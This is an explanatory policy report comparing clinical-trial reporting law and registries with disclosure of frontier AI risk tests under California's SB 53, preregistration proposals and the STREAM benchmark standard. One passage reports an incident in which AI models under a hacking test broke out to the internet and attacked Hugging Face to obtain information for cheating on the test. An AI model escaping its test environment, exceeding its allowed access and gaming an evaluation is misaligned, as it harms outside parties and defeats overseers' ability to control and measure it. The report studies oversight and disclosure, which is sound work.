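SB 53 does not specify how much a model must change to count as "substantially modified", which means its developer must publish a new report. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides.

Suppose that Northfield, the invented company from the previous section, releases a model that scores just below the company's biology threshold. Three months later it trains the model further on laboratory procedures, using less than 1 per cent of the original computing, and keeps the same name. The update makes the model much better at planning experiments. If Northfield's framework defines a substantial modification as a 50 per cent increase in computing, the company can release the update without a report. If the framework defines it as any update that gives the model a dangerous capability, Northfield has to publish a report.

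Northfield would do better to choose the capability rule, since its threshold concerns capability. But the company would need to test every update to find out whether the rule applied, and some developers update their models often. It could limit the work by running a short set of biology and cyber tests each time and a full assessment only if the scores rose. SB 53 permits this approach but also permits the weaker rule. The attorney general could seek a penalty if Northfield broke its own rule, but would find it harder to challenge the company for following a lax rule it had published.

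Trial law largely avoids this difficulty because the duty applies to each study. If a company tests a new dose of an old drug in a phase 3 trial, it must report the results of that trial, and nobody has to decide whether the drug has changed substantially. An AI law could likewise require a summary of every completed assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer would then have to report its tests of an update even if it considered the update minor. Developers might run fewer tests to avoid reporting them, so the law would also need to require a minimum set of tests.

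A further problem is that SB 53 does not require a public report on models that a company keeps for its own use. The requirement applies when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party for use. Sharing a model with an outside laboratory mainly to test it does not count. If only the developer's staff use a model, only the confidential summaries sent to the state cover it.

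The law does not define "internal use". The term probably covers engineers using an unreleased model to write code, but it is less clear whether it covers running the model in a test environment to measure its hacking ability. A company could say that it is evaluating the model, not using it, and leave the test out of its summary. The text does not settle the point, but the better reading is that a model able to act on computer systems is in use whenever it is running, because the danger is the same either way.

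A company can also abandon a model because its tests were alarming, and since it never deploys the model, it never has to publish the results. HHS extended trial reporting to unapproved products because companies seldom write up failures. The same reasoning applies to abandoned AI models, and other developers using similar methods would benefit from the warning. A short delay before publication, like the one for unapproved drugs, could protect trade secrets and give the company time to fix security weaknesses.

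### Models still in training

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied earlier in a model's development than SB 53 does. It would have required developers to put safety and security protocols in place before they began training, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but the public summary is not due until release.

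In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. They found an unknown flaw in a server, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test. SB 53 would never require OpenAI to publish a report on the prototype.

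The incident also fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Most categories of critical safety incident that developers must report to the state require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and stolen data does not meet that standard. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator might have argued that the attack qualified, but a company could reasonably have concluded that it did not.

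On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to change the law by "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, in a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models evading a company's own controls.

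News reports described this as a reversal. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but its position on SB 53 is less clear. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California to align its rules with international standards and avoid duplicating them. Diario TI notes that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name. The Next Web reports that the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it.

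Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suggested another motive in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said monitoring would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones, though the protections might still be necessary. If the monitoring duty applied only to large frontier developers, as the risk summary duty does, companies with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt.

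OpenAI's proposal addresses a gap, because an AI model can harm outsiders before its release, whereas a drug in a phase 1 trial mainly endangers the volunteers who agreed to take it. The case for leaving early studies out of the reporting duty is therefore weaker for AI. But the proposal as quoted covers monitoring and security, not publication. A company could monitor its models closely during training, record attempted break-ins and still have no duty to tell the public about them.

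The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* gives the end date as 31 August. The Next Web, citing Politico, had reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

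## Prespecified measures and selective reporting

A reporting law can cover every trial a company runs and still let the company choose which results to show. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, traced biased reporting to decisions about whether to publish a trial and, if so, which analyses and results to include. Researchers choosing what to include can mislead readers by leaving out a disappointing outcome or by changing which outcome counts as the main one after seeing the data.

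Suppose a trial measures pain, sleep and mood, with pain as the primary outcome, and only mood improves. If the researchers never write it up, doctors learn nothing from it. If they report mood and leave out pain, readers won't know that pain didn't improve. If they report all three but present mood as the primary outcome, readers will think the trial was mainly designed to test mood. Researchers call this last practice outcome switching.

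### Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline's trials of paroxetine in young people include examples of more than one of these failures. Studies 377 and 701 went unpublished, while Study 329 reached a journal in 2001. Its protocol named two primary outcomes, both based on a standard depression scale: the average change in score over eight weeks, and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. Paroxetine did not beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on either one. (A result is statistically significant, by the usual convention, if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time when the drug does nothing.)

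The article emphasised four other measures on which paroxetine beat placebo. One was the share of patients whose score fell to 8 or below, which was one of the two criteria in the original definition of a response. The article concluded that the drug was effective in adolescents. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data in the *BMJ* and found no significant benefit on any outcome the protocol had specified.

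Doctors reading the article in 2001 could not easily have spotted the change, because the company had not made the protocol public and the trial had ended before ClinicalTrials.gov opened.

### Comparing articles with the original plans

Measuring how common such changes are requires the protocols for a whole group of trials. Ethics committees have these because they approve each protocol before a trial starts. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used the files of the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark, which contained 274 protocols for randomised trials from 1994 and 1995. Of these trials, 172 never started, never finished or never appeared in a journal. The study compared the protocols of the other 102 with 122 published articles.

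The typical trial measured 27 outcomes. If a drug did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one would look statistically significant (1 − 0.95²⁷). Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a researcher who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results will often find one that looks significant.

In the median trial, the articles reported half of the efficacy outcomes and 65 per cent of the harm outcomes in too little detail for other researchers to combine them with results from other trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant efficacy outcomes as for non-significant ones. At that ratio, if articles fully reported 50 per cent of the non-significant outcomes, they would fully report 71 per cent of the significant ones. For harms the ratio was 4.7, but that estimate rests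 on only 18 trials and could plausibly be as low as 1.8 or as high as 12. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* found the same pattern in all four studies of this question, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7.

Chan and colleagues also asked the trials' researchers whether they had left anything out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but in all 42 cases the protocol or the article showed that they had. Those who explained an omission mostly said that the result was not statistically significant or clinically important, or that the journal was short of space.

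Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome, 51 (62 per cent) also had a major discrepancy in it between protocol and article. Researchers had demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted a non-primary outcome to primary in 12 and introduced an entirely new one in 11. Some trials had several of these changes. None of the articles mentioned them.

This evidence does not show that researchers usually switched outcomes to get a better result. Of the 51 trials, 16 had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Some protocols had never named a primary outcome to follow, and a measurement may prove impossible once a trial is under way. The stronger finding is that readers could not judge whether the changes were justified, because nobody had told them about the changes.

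### What registration exposes

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, so outsiders can see a version of the plan without access to an ethics committee's files. Suppose a sponsor registers pain after twelve weeks as its primary outcome, and the last participant finishes in November. In December the sponsor edits the entry to say pain after six weeks. Anyone who opens the entry's history can see both versions with their dates. The dates do not prove bias, since the sponsor may have made the decision before it saw any results, but it is up to the sponsor to explain why it changed the time point after the last visit.

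Comparing a registry entry with the published article works only if the entry is early and precise. In *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, reported in high-ranking journals and indexed in 2008. Only 147, fewer than half, had a clear primary outcome in a registry before the trial ended. In 46 of those, the registered outcome differed from the published one. The researchers could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. This is better evidence of motive than the Danish study offers, though the sample is small.

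Three later studies found changes to prespecified measures in a quarter to a third of the trials they could compare. They are *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, and *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, which drew its articles at random from medical databases.

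| Source | Documents compared | Trials | Trials with a changed primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Protocols and articles, Denmark | 82 | 51 (62%) |
| Mathieu and colleagues | Registry entries and articles, three specialties | 147 | 46 (31%) |
| *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* | Registry entries and articles, random selection | 389 | 130 (33%) |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | Registry entries and articles, gastroenterology and hepatology | 285 | 76 (27%) |
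| *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* | First registry entries and articles, specialty society journals | 413 | 109 (26%), plus 55 too vague to compare |

Registration may explain some of the fall from 62 per cent, but so may differences in how the comparisons were made. The registry comparisons mostly leave out trials that sponsors registered late or vaguely, and a sponsor that registers only "improvement in symptoms" can publish almost any measure without contradicting its entry. A full protocol also gives a checker more detail to compare than a registry entry does.

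### Why journals let changes through

A registry lets people see that a trial's measures have changed, but only if they check it. The registry entry is on a different website from the manuscript, and unless a journal makes this check routine, a reviewer can recommend an article without opening the registry entry.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials as they came out in five leading journals, all of which had endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, and sent a correction letter about each misreported trial. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the team checked 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016. The articles omitted 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter.

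The journals published 23 of the letters, and some journals published none. The team also found that editors often misunderstood the guidelines their own journals had endorsed. The project gave every outcome equal weight, so a missing secondary blood test counted as much as a missing main result. An editor could therefore reasonably have found some of the letters trivial, but that does not explain why a journal would refuse all of them.

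The Final Rule requires sponsors to report results for the outcomes they registered, regardless of what a journal publishes, so readers can compare the registry's results with those in the article.

### The trials that never appeared

Comparing registry entries with published articles reveals omitted and switched outcomes. Finding unpublished trials requires a full list of the studies that should have been reported.

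For antidepressants, the FDA's files contained that list. A company that wants a drug approved must tell the agency about every trial it intends to rely on, including the methods fixed in advance, and then report results using those methods. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs in adults and searched for matching journal articles.

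The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that presented them as positive, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen 94 per cent of the published trials presented as positive, while the FDA had judged 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

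The team could tell the failures apart because it had both the list of trials and their original outcomes. Twenty-three trials, including one with a positive result, were not published. Of the 11 misleading articles, nine omitted the primary outcome and two demoted it below a better result. Together these choices made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. The average difference between drug and placebo groups was 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients' scores vary) in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

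Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had not submitted the articles or the journals had rejected them. The drugs worked on average, but less well than the literature suggested.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs). Six of the remaining eight were never published. The company behind the other two combined them in a single article and handled missing patient data by a method that was not the primary one, which turned two failures into a significant result. The overstatement of the drugs' effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

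It is unclear how much of this change is due to the 2007 law. Policy changes probably played a major role, according to the follow-up, but lawsuits and bad publicity had put antidepressant makers under particular pressure, and 30 trials of four drugs are a small sample. Still, reporting improved in the trials with disappointing results, where there was the most room for improvement.

### AI tests without a list

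Nobody publishes a comparable list of the tests that AI developers run. When a system card reports six biology tests, a reader cannot tell whether the company ran six or sixteen. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell et al., 2026) examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies had chosen the reported tests or whether they had run others. The paper argues that outsiders cannot know whether developers are hiding bad results, but it does not claim that they are.

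All three failures from medicine have counterparts in AI risk assessment. A company may abandon a model and never publish its results, drop one test from the model card, or decide after seeing the scores which format, prompt or cut-off will count. The lack of a prespecified plan is as much of a problem as the lack of a full list of evaluations. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. None of the three stated concretely what result would have overturned the company's conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether the company changed that criterion after seeing the scores.

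### The Virology Capabilities Test

An openly reported test can still mislead if its format is wrong, as happened with the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built it to measure whether a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent, which suggests that the newer model was no better at virology.

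SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. In its tests using that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

A harder format can bring out a difference between models. Suppose each question lists five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that is right about 81 per cent of statements gets all five right 35 per cent of the time (0.81⁵), and one that is right about 85 per cent gets all five right 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). The four-point gap per statement becomes a nine-point gap per question. The real test is less tidy, but the principle holds. Partial knowledge may be enough when a question requires only one correct choice.

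Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the easier format's ceiling. That is plausible, but the format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

Readers of the o3 report had no warning that the test format might be hiding an improvement, and a developer that wanted two models to look alike could get the same result on purpose. There is no sign of misconduct by OpenAI. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI made the questions harder by switching from multiple choice to open answers, and explained the change clearly.

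### Picking one run out of five

AI models usually give slightly different answers each time, so test scores vary between runs. A company can repeat a test in an afternoon, which makes it easy to collect several scores and report only one.

Suppose that Northfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, sets a danger threshold of 60 per cent on a biology test, and that its new model's true average is exactly 60 per cent. A single run is then equally likely to score above or below the threshold. If Northfield runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will be below the threshold unless all five runs land above it, which happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Northfield can therefore report a genuine score below the threshold about 97 per cent of the time.

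Reporting only the lowest score from five runs can also make a more clearly dangerous model appear to be below the threshold. If only one run in five falls below the threshold, the lowest of five will be below it 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

These figures assume the runs are independent. If most of the variation comes from which questions are on the test, and every run uses the same questions, the scores will cluster and picking the lowest will make less difference. But a developer can also choose among prompts, tools, model versions and ways of grading, and each choice is another chance to find a low score.

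A prespecified rule removes the advantage. Northfield could commit to reporting the average of all five runs, which would bring the odds back to about even. Committing to the highest score instead would overstate the model's typical performance, but it may be more sensible for a danger test, because someone trying to misuse a model can ask many times and keep the best answer. Either rule is defensible if Northfield picks it before seeing the scores.

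### Preregistering AI tests

Carro and colleagues propose PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering evaluations. The evaluators set out their goals, choose and justify a method, and decide how they will analyse the data. Under the online version, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, they then submit the plan to a repository that records the date before they collect the full data. At the end they add a final report that documents and explains every departure from the plan. The evaluators may change the plan, for example if pilot tests show that it needs changing, as long as they record what they did.

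For Northfield, the registered plan might be short:

> We will test internal model version 6b, with safeguards off, on the biology set with open answers. We will run the test five times and report the average and all five scores. The threshold is 60 per cent. After a pilot, but before the full runs, we added that the model may use a search tool.

The protocol is voluntary, and its designers consider it most valuable for small and medium-sized teams, not frontier laboratories. None of their six worked cases is a dangerous-capability evaluation of a current frontier model. The closest is a search for prompts that make GPT-3, an old model, state falsehoods.

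Developers also have reasonable objections, the most important of which concerns elicitation. A tester who finds a better prompt halfway through ought to use it, because sticking to the registered prompt would understate what the model can do. Preregistration can allow this if the plan fixes the measure, the threshold and the rule for choosing among runs, but lets the tester improve the prompts and log each improvement. Open-ended red-teaming is harder to preregister because the testers do not know in advance what they are looking for. A company could label that work exploratory, as trial researchers do with unplanned analyses, and preregister only the tests on which its verdict depends.

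Publishing the plan in advance could also reveal an unreleased product or help an attacker by describing a weapons test in detail. The company could instead deposit a sealed plan, get a dated receipt, and publish the plan with redactions when it releases the model. The public would lose the chance to comment beforehand but could still check the results against the plan.

Human uplift studies are the easiest to preregister because they already resemble clinical trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about the many hidden choices in these studies, such as the model's settings, the prompts and the analysis, and about the risks of not fixing them in advance. For new claims that AI caused an effect, the guidelines also set a standard that chance alone should meet no more than 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 5 per cent.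 This protects against hype, but in a danger test it could backfire if a company treated a result that fell short of the standard as proof of safety, since a small study will usually miss a real effect. Northfield's plan for an uplift study would therefore need to state how large an effect the study could rule out.

### Registries of models and of tests

A preregistered plan helps with the tests a company chooses to register. Counting the missing ones takes a register that companies have to use.

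*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments create registries of frontier models. Before deploying a qualifying model, developers would register it and report its size, the computing power used in training, and the methods and results of any evaluations they had carried out. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments would fine companies that did not comply, and businesses using a frontier model would have to check that it was registered. To keep the burden low, the registries would mostly collect information that developers already have and would not involve licensing.

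The proposed registry would give regulators far more information than they get now, but it would not allow the kind of check for missing results that Turner and colleagues made on antidepressant trials. A company would file after testing, when it already knew the scores, and a model it abandoned would never appear. Under the proposal, the registry would also be "pragmatically confidential", which is understandable given what it would contain, but outsiders could not count what had been filed. The FDA had the antidepressant results for years before outside researchers obtained the older reviews through freedom of information requests.

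Hill, in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, goes further and proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov". Organisations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. High-risk systems would have to meet safety thresholds before use, a requirement closer to the FDA's role than to that of ClinicalTrials.gov. The one-page proposal does not specify which tests a company would have to list, so it offers little help with selective reporting.

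A register of tests would suit that purpose better than a register of models. A developer would open an entry before running any test that its safety verdict might depend on, and would close it only after recording a result or a reason for stopping. The register would therefore include entries for abandoned models and dropped tests. This could be a lot of work, since a developer may test dozens of versions of a model during training. Limiting the duty to tests that the company's own safety framework relies on would keep the work manageable, but would also give the company a reason to name fewer tests in the framework.

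Prespecification is also harder to verify for AI tests because companies can easily run them in private. A clinical trial needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee's approval, so many people outside the company know that it exists. Northfield could run its biology test on a Monday, see the score, and register its plan for the test on Tuesday. The registry date would show when the company filed the plan, but not whether it had already seen the results. To check this, an auditor would need access to the company's computing logs, which record when each test ran and on which model.

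## Required data fields for trial results and AI tests

A prespecified plan sets what a sponsor will measure, but the sponsor could still describe the results too vaguely to be useful. For example, "Patients on the drug improved more than those on placebo" leaves out how much more, how many patients took part and how many dropped out. The US results database therefore has sponsors fill in a form. Section 11.48 of the Final Rule (available in full in the eCFR) lists the required items, and the registry's *results definitions* explain what to enter in each field.

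A hypothetical trial shows how the required fields work. Suppose a company, Ashdown, tests a new antidepressant on 300 adolescents, half of whom take a placebo. The protocol names one primary outcome, the average improvement on a depression scale after eight weeks. The analysis plan includes everyone who started, using the last recorded score for anyone who left early. After the trial, but before filling in the results form, Ashdown announces in a press release that patients who completed treatment improved by 12 points on the drug and 9.5 on placebo, a statistically significant difference.

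| Item in Ashdown's entry | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 150 | 150 |
| Completed | 105 | 132 |
| Average improvement, everyone who started | 10.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Average improvement, completers only | 12.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Participants with a serious adverse event | 9 | 2 |
| Participants with agitation | 12 (8%) | 4 (3%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 1 | 0 |

### Participants

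The first part of the form, participant flow, covers how many people started and completed the trial in each arm. The system subtracts the second number from the first to get the number who left. Ashdown's entry therefore shows that 45 people left the drug arm and 18 left the placebo arm, which the press release did not mention.

Sponsors can also say why people left, choosing from a list that includes side effects, death and lack of efficacy. Reasons are optional, but a sponsor that gives any must account for everyone who left. If Ashdown reports that 20 people in the drug arm lost touch with the clinic, it must also give reasons for the other 25.

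The next part describes the participants at the start of the trial. Sponsors must give age, sex or gender, race, ethnicity if they collected it, and any other starting measure used to analyse the primary outcome. Ashdown's main result is a change in score, so it must give the average starting score in each arm. Readers can then see whether the drug group began the trial more depressed than the placebo group and so had more room to improve.

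### Outcomes and statistical analyses

The sponsor must report every primary and secondary outcome, with its metric, time point, unit and value in each arm. It must label each outcome as primary, secondary, other prespecified or post hoc (chosen afterwards). When a sponsor first opens the results section, the system copies in the outcomes from the registration, so Ashdown would have to edit that list to drop one. A sponsor that has not finished collecting data for a secondary outcome can report it later, normally within a year of the last measurement.

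Each outcome also needs a count of the people analysed. If that differs from the number assigned to the arm, the sponsor must explain why. This count shows that Ashdown's press release was misleading, because the 12-point improvement was based on 105 of the 150 people. The 45 who left had improved by only about 5 points. With them included, the drug beat placebo by 0.6 points.

Sponsors must also give a measure of spread or precision, such as a standard deviation, which lets outsiders do their own calculations. If scores in both of Ashdown's groups have a standard deviation of 9 points, anyone can work out that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 2.6, so the drug may be no better than placebo, or even slightly worse. Without the standard deviation, a reader could not tell whether the 0.6-point difference reflected a real effect or chance, and researchers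 could not easily combine the trial with others.

A sponsor must submit a statistical analysis if it prespecified the analysis and carried it out, if it had already made the analysis public, or if the FDA had asked for it on a primary outcome. Ashdown must therefore submit both the comparison of all 300 participants, which is in its plan, and the comparison of completers, which is in its press release. The rule doesn't cover an analysis that a company planned and never ran, though a reader could find it in the plan.

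### Adverse events

Sponsors report harms in three tables, one for deaths from any cause, one for every serious adverse event, and one for other adverse events that affected more than 5 per cent of people in any arm. For each event, they give the number of people affected and the number at risk, so readers can calculate the rate in each group.

Deaths, like other adverse events, count regardless of cause. Ashdown's one death would count even if it resulted from a car crash, because a drug that makes people drowsy could cause crashes.

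The 5 per cent rule keeps the third table to a readable length, but it can leave out related symptoms that are recorded under different names. In an arm of 150 people, an event must affect at least 8 of them to exceed 5 per cent. Suppose 7 of Ashdown's patients on the drug became restless and 7 others became irritable. If the company records these as separate events, neither has to appear in the table, although 14 people (9 per cent) had closely related symptoms. The registry also does not require a standard vocabulary for naming events, so a sponsor could still enter suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", as New York accused GlaxoSmithKline of doing. If the behaviour put someone in hospital, the event would appear among the serious ones, but possibly still under a misleading name.

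Sponsors must also say how they looked for side effects and for how long. Investigators who go through a questionnaire with every patient each week usually find more problems than those who wait for patients to complain. A low number of recorded side effects may therefore mean that the drug is safe or that investigators did not ask patients about them.

### The protocol and investigators' contracts

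The sponsor uploads the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, including amendments that the ethics board approved. It may black out personal details and trade secrets, but not information that the rule requires it to report elsewhere. For example, Ashdown could black out how it makes the drug, but not the trial's primary outcome.

If the lead investigator does not work for the sponsor, the sponsor must also disclose any agreement that restricts the investigator from discussing or publishing the results after the trial. The rule does not ban such agreements, but disclosure lets readers know that an investigator who says nothing about a trial may not be free to speak.

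The entries contain only summary figures, not data on individual patients, according to the registry's *About the Results Database*. The form's box for a study's limitations is optional and holds up to 500 characters. Sponsors do not have to report how many people they turned away before the trial began, although that number would help doctors judge whether the participants resemble their own patients.

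### Registry entries and journal articles compared

Researchers can check whether a registry's form elicits more information than a journal article by comparing the two for the same trial. In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) randomly sampled 600 completed phase 3 and 4 drug trials with results on the registry. Half of the 594 eligible trials had no matching journal article. For 202 of the others, the team compared the registry entry with the article item by item.

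| Item | Trials reporting it on the registry | Trials reporting it in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events in each group | 99% | 63% |
| Spread or precision of the main result (107 trials with an averaged score) | 96% | 64% |
| People analysed in each group | 96% | 88% |
| People who stopped treatment in each group | 91% | 69% |
| Number of events (73 trials with a yes-or-no outcome) | 55% | 66% |
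| People assessed for eligibility | 1% | 65% |

The registry's lead probably comes from its required fields. Better research cannot explain it, since both columns describe the same trials. The registry did far better on items that sponsors had to enter, and it almost never included the number of people assessed for eligibility, which they did not have to enter. The gap in the number of events may also come from the form, which accepts a percentage where an article might give a count.

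The sample included only trials whose results were already on the registry, so it cannot show how many sponsors reported nothing. Industry funded 85 per cent of the 202 trials, and companies may fill in forms more carefully than universities do.

Later studies found a similar pattern for side effects. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at 202 published trials whose registry entries listed serious adverse events. In 30 of them (15 per cent), the article did not mention any or said there were none. In *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, all 99 registry entries for trials of hay fever and similar allergies covered serious and other adverse events, while only 21 of the 45 published articles reported them completely. All 17 trials that ended after the Final Rule took effect also reported deaths from any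 cause, as the rule requires.

However, the registry and the journal article often disagree. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of the phase 3 trials they checked in high-impact journals. Comparing the two sources cannot show which figure is right, and the registry is not always the fuller one. In the allergy trials, five articles differed from the registry on how many people withdrew because of side effects, and four of the five gave a higher number.

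Riveros and colleagues could not compare the main result in the registry with the one in the article for 96 of their 202 trials, mostly because one or both lacked a figure, but sometimes because the sponsor had analysed the data in different ways. In one trial, the registry gave each group's final score and the article gave the change from the start. Required fields make sponsors enter a number in the registry but do not ensure that they report the same number elsewhere.

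### STREAM

No law requires AI developers to fill in a form like this for their capability tests. The closest thing to one is STREAM, the voluntary standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and had five people grade two real model reports with a draft to see whether their scores agreed. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

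- **Threat relevance:** the danger the test concerns, the scores that would suggest the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question
- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** the model versions tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability
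- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions
- **Baseline:** how well people do on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- **Interpretation:** the company's conclusion, the results that would have changed it, predictions about future models, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any disagreement about what they mean

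A report earns half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for giving more detail. For uncertainty, a developer meets the minimum by reporting a measure such as a 95 per cent confidence interval, and earns the full point by also stating how many times it ran the test. For human baselines, the minimum is the number of people and their qualifications, and the full point also requires explaining how the developer recruited them. If all the experts came from one laboratory, the developer must say so.

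Sponsors of phase 3 trials normally give patients something very close to the product they hope to sell, but AI companies often test an early version of a model and release a later, more capable one. The criterion on model versions therefore requires the developer to state, at a minimum, which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model and which safeguards were on. If it tested only earlier versions, full credit requires an estimate of how far their abilities differ from those of the released model.

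All this information has to appear in the model report itself, so that readers do not have to piece the evidence together from several documents. A human score that the benchmark's designers published elsewhere does not count. Missing facts are often the easiest to supply, since the developer only has to copy them in.

Some details could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Under STREAM, a developer can leave these out and still earn credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body, called an attestation. Trial law has no equivalent because a sponsor seldom needs to hide a result for public safety.

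### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues graded every chemical and biological benchmark in the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports against STREAM. At most 23 criteria apply to a single test, because a report answers only one set of questions on grading, depending on whether people or software did it, and one on baselines. For each criterion, the researchers recorded the best score that any test in any of the three reports achieved. The best score was full credit for 8 criteria, partial credit for 8 and no credit for 7.

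These figures make the individual reports look better than they are, because they combine the best parts of all three. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented example, a laboratory protocol test called ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risks. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. These counts include partly met criteria.

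Much of the missing information was probably easy to add. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The original chart showed steady progress but not that the model was working at expert level. The new chart also has a flaw. On one of the tests, about virology, the experts had answered a harder version than the model did, which makes the model look better by comparison. STREAM requires a note on this difference.

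The 7 unmet criteria included three that the researchers singled out:

- an example question from each test
- a detailed account of elicitation
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion

Developers may have had reasons to leave out example questions and details of their elicitation methods. A question could reveal something dangerous, or it could end up in the training data of future models, which would then learn the answer. A detailed account of elicitation could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the most sensitive words in the question and sharing the full elicitation methods with an independent third party.

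A company that doesn't say which test results would have changed its conclusion could cite secrecy, but it has a better excuse if it weighs many tests together, as Anthropic does for its CB-2 threshold. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk. A company could revise that set later.

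The three researchers who did the grading had helped write STREAM, and they say reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. To limit bias, two of them graded most of the tests separately before all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object. They picked reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower.

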